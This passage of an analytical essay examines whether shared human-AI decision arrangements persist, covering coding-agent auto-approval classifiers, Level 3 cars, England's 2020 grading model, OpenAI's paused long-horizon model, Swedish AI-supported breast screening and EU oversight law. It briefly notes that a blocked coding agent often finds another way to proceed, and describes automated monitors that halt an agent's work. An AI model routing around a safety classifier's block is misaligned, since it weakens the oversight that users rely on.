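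The new default also makes later figures harder to interpret. Experienced users who chose automatic approval before August had to change a setting, which suggests that they wanted it. If most users are in auto mode a year from now, many of them may never have chosen it. A supplier can move thousands of people from one approval setting to another in a day. This has no close parallel among joint ventures, because each partner has to agree to new terms.

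OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Cursor's code editor have also added automatic review modes. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and the agent can often find another way to proceed, so Cursor interrupts the user in only about 7% of conversations.

In all these products, a person still sets the task and can inspect the result. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves. Programmers have moved from approving each action to handling exceptions, which is a large step toward automation, but they still share decisions with the AI.

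Product design may explain some of this movement. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 reported incidents in which agents failed the people using or encountering them. They argue that people often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the final result, and need more controls in between. A programmer might want to approve changes to the customer database but not to the colour of a button. If her software offers only "ask every time" and "never ask", she may choose "never ask" even though she would rather share the decisions. Adding an option between the two could prevent this.

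Organisations are taking different paths. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking and aviation. Two of the researchers had earlier published a ladder of five levels leading to autonomous software engineering, but after the interviews they concluded that a single ladder leaves out too much. One aviation software company had AI generate 22% of its production code, while a practitioner at a services firm called AI "a genius junior engineer" whose work needed constant checking. The team argues that more autonomy is not better in itself, and that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as its ability to check the results allows. The interviews took place only in March and April 2026, with participants chosen for variety, so the study can show that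 different mixes of human and AI work exist but not how long they last.

Arrangements in which people and AI share decisions can also become more common while each one moves toward automation, just as the number of alliances can grow while the typical alliance gets shorter. According to a later study by Anthropic, the share of projects showing activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Many of those projects presumably had no AI to share decisions with before.

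### Cars that hand back control

Some carmakers have moved the other way, at least for now. Engineers classify driving systems by level:

- Level 2: the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.
- Level 3: the driver may look away in certain conditions, but has to take over when the car asks.
- Level 4: the car needs no supervision within the conditions it is designed for.

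Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. It worked only in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later at up to 95 km/h. The American version worked only at up to about 64 km/h, in clear daylight, on certain highways in California and Nevada. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year to use it.

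S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that three companies have pulled back from Level 3. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. BMW decided to drop its system from the updated 7 Series, though its head of research said the company would return to Level 3 if it became profitable. Mercedes was expected to leave Drive Pilot out of the new versions of its two flagship cars, and had done so by late 2026.

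Reports differ on what Mercedes will do next. Motor1's *Mercedes était 'trop en avance' sur la conduite sans les mains* and Hindustan Times' *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* both say that the company intends to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. Both rely on one conversation with its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, who thinks Mercedes introduced Level 3 too early. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* draws on several statements and is more cautious. In June the head of driver assistance said that Mercedes was not giving up on Level 3, and in October Burzer described a new version, for speeds up to 130 km/h, as a possible step in the coming years, though nobody has given a date. Burzer expects Level 4 in Mercedes cars only after 2030.

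The retreat comes partly from the sharing itself. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* describes the difficulty of handing control to a driver who has not been watching. Suppose she needs ten seconds to put down her book, look around and take the wheel. In that time the car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h, or about 360 metres at 130 km/h. It has to drive that distance safely in a situation it may not be able to handle for long. Drivers want a system that works at motorway speeds, but higher speeds make it harder to build.

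Liability adds to the problem. The driver stays responsible at Level 2, but the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving. A carmaker that moves from Level 2 to Level 3 takes on the legal risk but still needs a person ready behind the wheel. A robotaxi company takes on a similar risk but doesn't have to pay a driver.

Other reasons have little to do with sharing. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, were expensive. Mercedes ended its contract with their supplier, which later went bankrupt. An international rule now allows Level 3 at up to 130 km/h, but each country has to adopt it. S&P Global says few have, and names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany. A fully automated car would also need expensive sensors and legal approval.

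Mercedes's replacement for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, automates more of the driving but returns responsibility for all of it to the driver. The new Level 2 system can change lanes, turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights in the city, none of which Drive Pilot was built to do. The driver has to stay alert while doing less, and people who oversee coding agents face much the same difficulty.

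S&P Global forecasts that Level 3 will keep growing between 2026 and 2030, though far more slowly than advanced Level 2 systems, and notes that carmakers from China to North America still say they will pursue it. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* noted in November 2026 that driverless taxis are spreading. If private cars eventually follow them to Level 4, the 2026 retreat from Level 3 may turn out to have been only a temporary move away from automation.

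### Exam grades in England

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, completely withdrew an automated decision system in 2020. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual used a statistical model to set A-level grades, which universities use to select students. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Except in small classes, the model assigned grades based on the ranking and the school's past results, and made little use of the teachers' estimates.

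The model lowered about 39% of the estimates. Students protested that it penalised strong candidates at schools with weak records, and four days after publishing the results the government agreed to give each student the teachers' estimate or the model's grade, whichever was higher. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, teachers set the grades without such a model.

This was a return to people, though Ofqual's model was much simpler than a modern AI system. The government could make the change within days because it already had the teachers' estimates. A hospital or bank that had stopped training people to make a decision could not go back so quickly. The return also caused grades to rise sharply, and universities had to find places for more students than they had planned for.

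The case is weaker evidence that shared decisions are inherently unstable. The teachers knew which students were exceptional, but the design used little of that knowledge. A formula that gave their estimates more weight might have survived. The grades were also public and affected hundreds of thousands of families on the same day, so they met more immediate and organised opposition than most automated decisions do.

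### A pause at OpenAI

An organisation can also stop using an AI system without giving the system's decisions to anyone else. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents that its earlier tests had not predicted. It restored limited access after adding new tests, further training and closer monitoring.

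During the pause, employees might have done the model's work themselves, given it to an older model or left it undone. Only the first would be a return to people, and OpenAI does not report which happened. The same question applies to any suspended system. If a city switches off a program that selects restaurants for inspection, its inspectors may choose the restaurants again or inspect fewer.

When the model came back, its users gained a say in whether it should continue its work. A monitoring system follows the whole course of that work and can halt it until the user decides. This change resembles what happened in the Spanish alliances whose partners renegotiated their contracts without separating. But the monitoring is automated, so users decide only in the cases it flags. OpenAI's account is the only evidence of how well the new arrangement worked, and it covers just a few weeks of limited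 use.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can share decisions well comes from the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images. In the trial's AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, so even low-risk examinations were read by a radiologist. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

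The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (HealthDay, 2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reports the final results. It compares interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some are cancers that the screening missed.

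| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did. It is much weaker evidence that AI-supported screening leads to fewer interval cancers. The two groups' counts differed by 11, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between counts of this size if both methods were equally good.

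The other results more clearly favour combining radiologists with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without increasing false alarms, and it reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Double reading 100 examinations takes 200 readings, so a 44% reduction leaves 112. If every examination was read at least once, about 88 were read once and 12 were read twice.

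MASAI compared radiologists working with AI to radiologists working without it, but not to AI working alone. Its results therefore give hospitals a reason to adopt shared reading, but little evidence about whether they should later remove the last radiologist. Testing that would require a third group in which no radiologist read the low-risk examinations.

The trial also could not show that the mix lasts, because the protocol fixed how the program and the radiologists divided the work. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening and that it expects more to join. These regions can change the division whenever they like. Radiologists who specialise in breast screening are scarce, which gives hospitals a reason to let the program clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist. But a missed cancer is very harmful, and radiologists who read fewer examinations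 have more time for the difficult ones. How the regions divide the work five years from now would be better evidence of whether the mix lasts than the trial itself.

### Human oversight by law

Shared decisions can also last because the law forbids full automation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include grading students, selecting job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it.

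*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed these duties. They are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act rules out high-risk systems that nobody can oversee, but it doesn't require an organization to use AI at all. A university could comply by having its lecturers do all the grading. The article also doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A lecturer might grade every essay with a program's advice, or examine only the essays that the program flags as difficult. The law therefore prevents a move to full automation, but it lets organizations return decisions to people or change how they divide the work between people and AI.

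Requiring human oversight can also keep decisions shared in name only. Suppose a company has one employee approve a program's rejections of 1,000 job applications in an eight-hour day. She has 29 seconds for each, so in practice the program decides. A regulator could argue that this is not effective oversight, but would have to examine how she spends her day to find out. Anthropic warns in its study of autonomy that rules requiring approval of every action could cause friction without making anyone safer. Anthropic would benefit from looser rules, though the 97% approval rate gives its warning some support.

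The postponement means researchers could record how companies in the EU and elsewhere share decisions between people and AI before December 2027, then see what changes. If EU companies keep their human reviewers while similar companies elsewhere drop them, the law is probably why EU companies still share decisions. If both keep them, the reviewers are presumably worth their cost.

### How often do mixed regimes end?

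The answer depends first on what counts as the end of a mixed regime. The table uses two tests: a strict one that counts only a complete takeover by people or the AI, and a loose one that counts any shift of decisions or responsibility.

| Case | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Still mixed | Toward automation |
| Level 3 cars at BMW and Mercedes | Still mixed, at Level 2 | Responsibility back to the driver |
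| A-level grades | Ended | Back to teachers |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Interrupted, then mixed again | Toward closer supervision |
| Swedish breast screening | Still mixed | Toward automation, compared with two human readers |

One of the five cases has ended under the strict test, and all five have moved under the loose test. Neither count shows how often mixed regimes end, because the cases come from what companies, journalists and researchers chose to publish.

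Differences in publicity could even make the trend appear to run the opposite way. Suppose that in one year 1,000 organisations quietly stop reviewing an AI's decisions, while 50 withdraw an AI system and go back to people. If outsiders hear about 2% of the organisations that automated and 60% of those that withdrew, they will know of 20 moves toward automation and 30 returns to people. Most of the cases they know of would be returns to people, although about 95% of the changes were toward automation.

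Collections of incidents record failures, so a company that shares decisions with an AI for ten years without trouble would not appear in them. Wang and colleagues started from 3,754 records in two public databases and found that the reports rarely described approval requirements consistently enough to compare.

A supplier's own records are biased in the other direction. Anthropic can see sessions in which people use Claude Code, but not the work of a team that abandons the agent and writes its own code again, so the remaining users may be the ones most comfortable with automation. Software also makes up nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic observed among its business customers, and programmers can test an agent's work more easily than doctors or lawyers can.

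To measure the hazard rate, researchers would have to list mixed regimes as they begin and follow every one, including the uneventful ones. As with joint ventures, they would also need to count each type of ending separately, record changes from one mix to another, and compare mixed regimes with decisions that one party makes alone.
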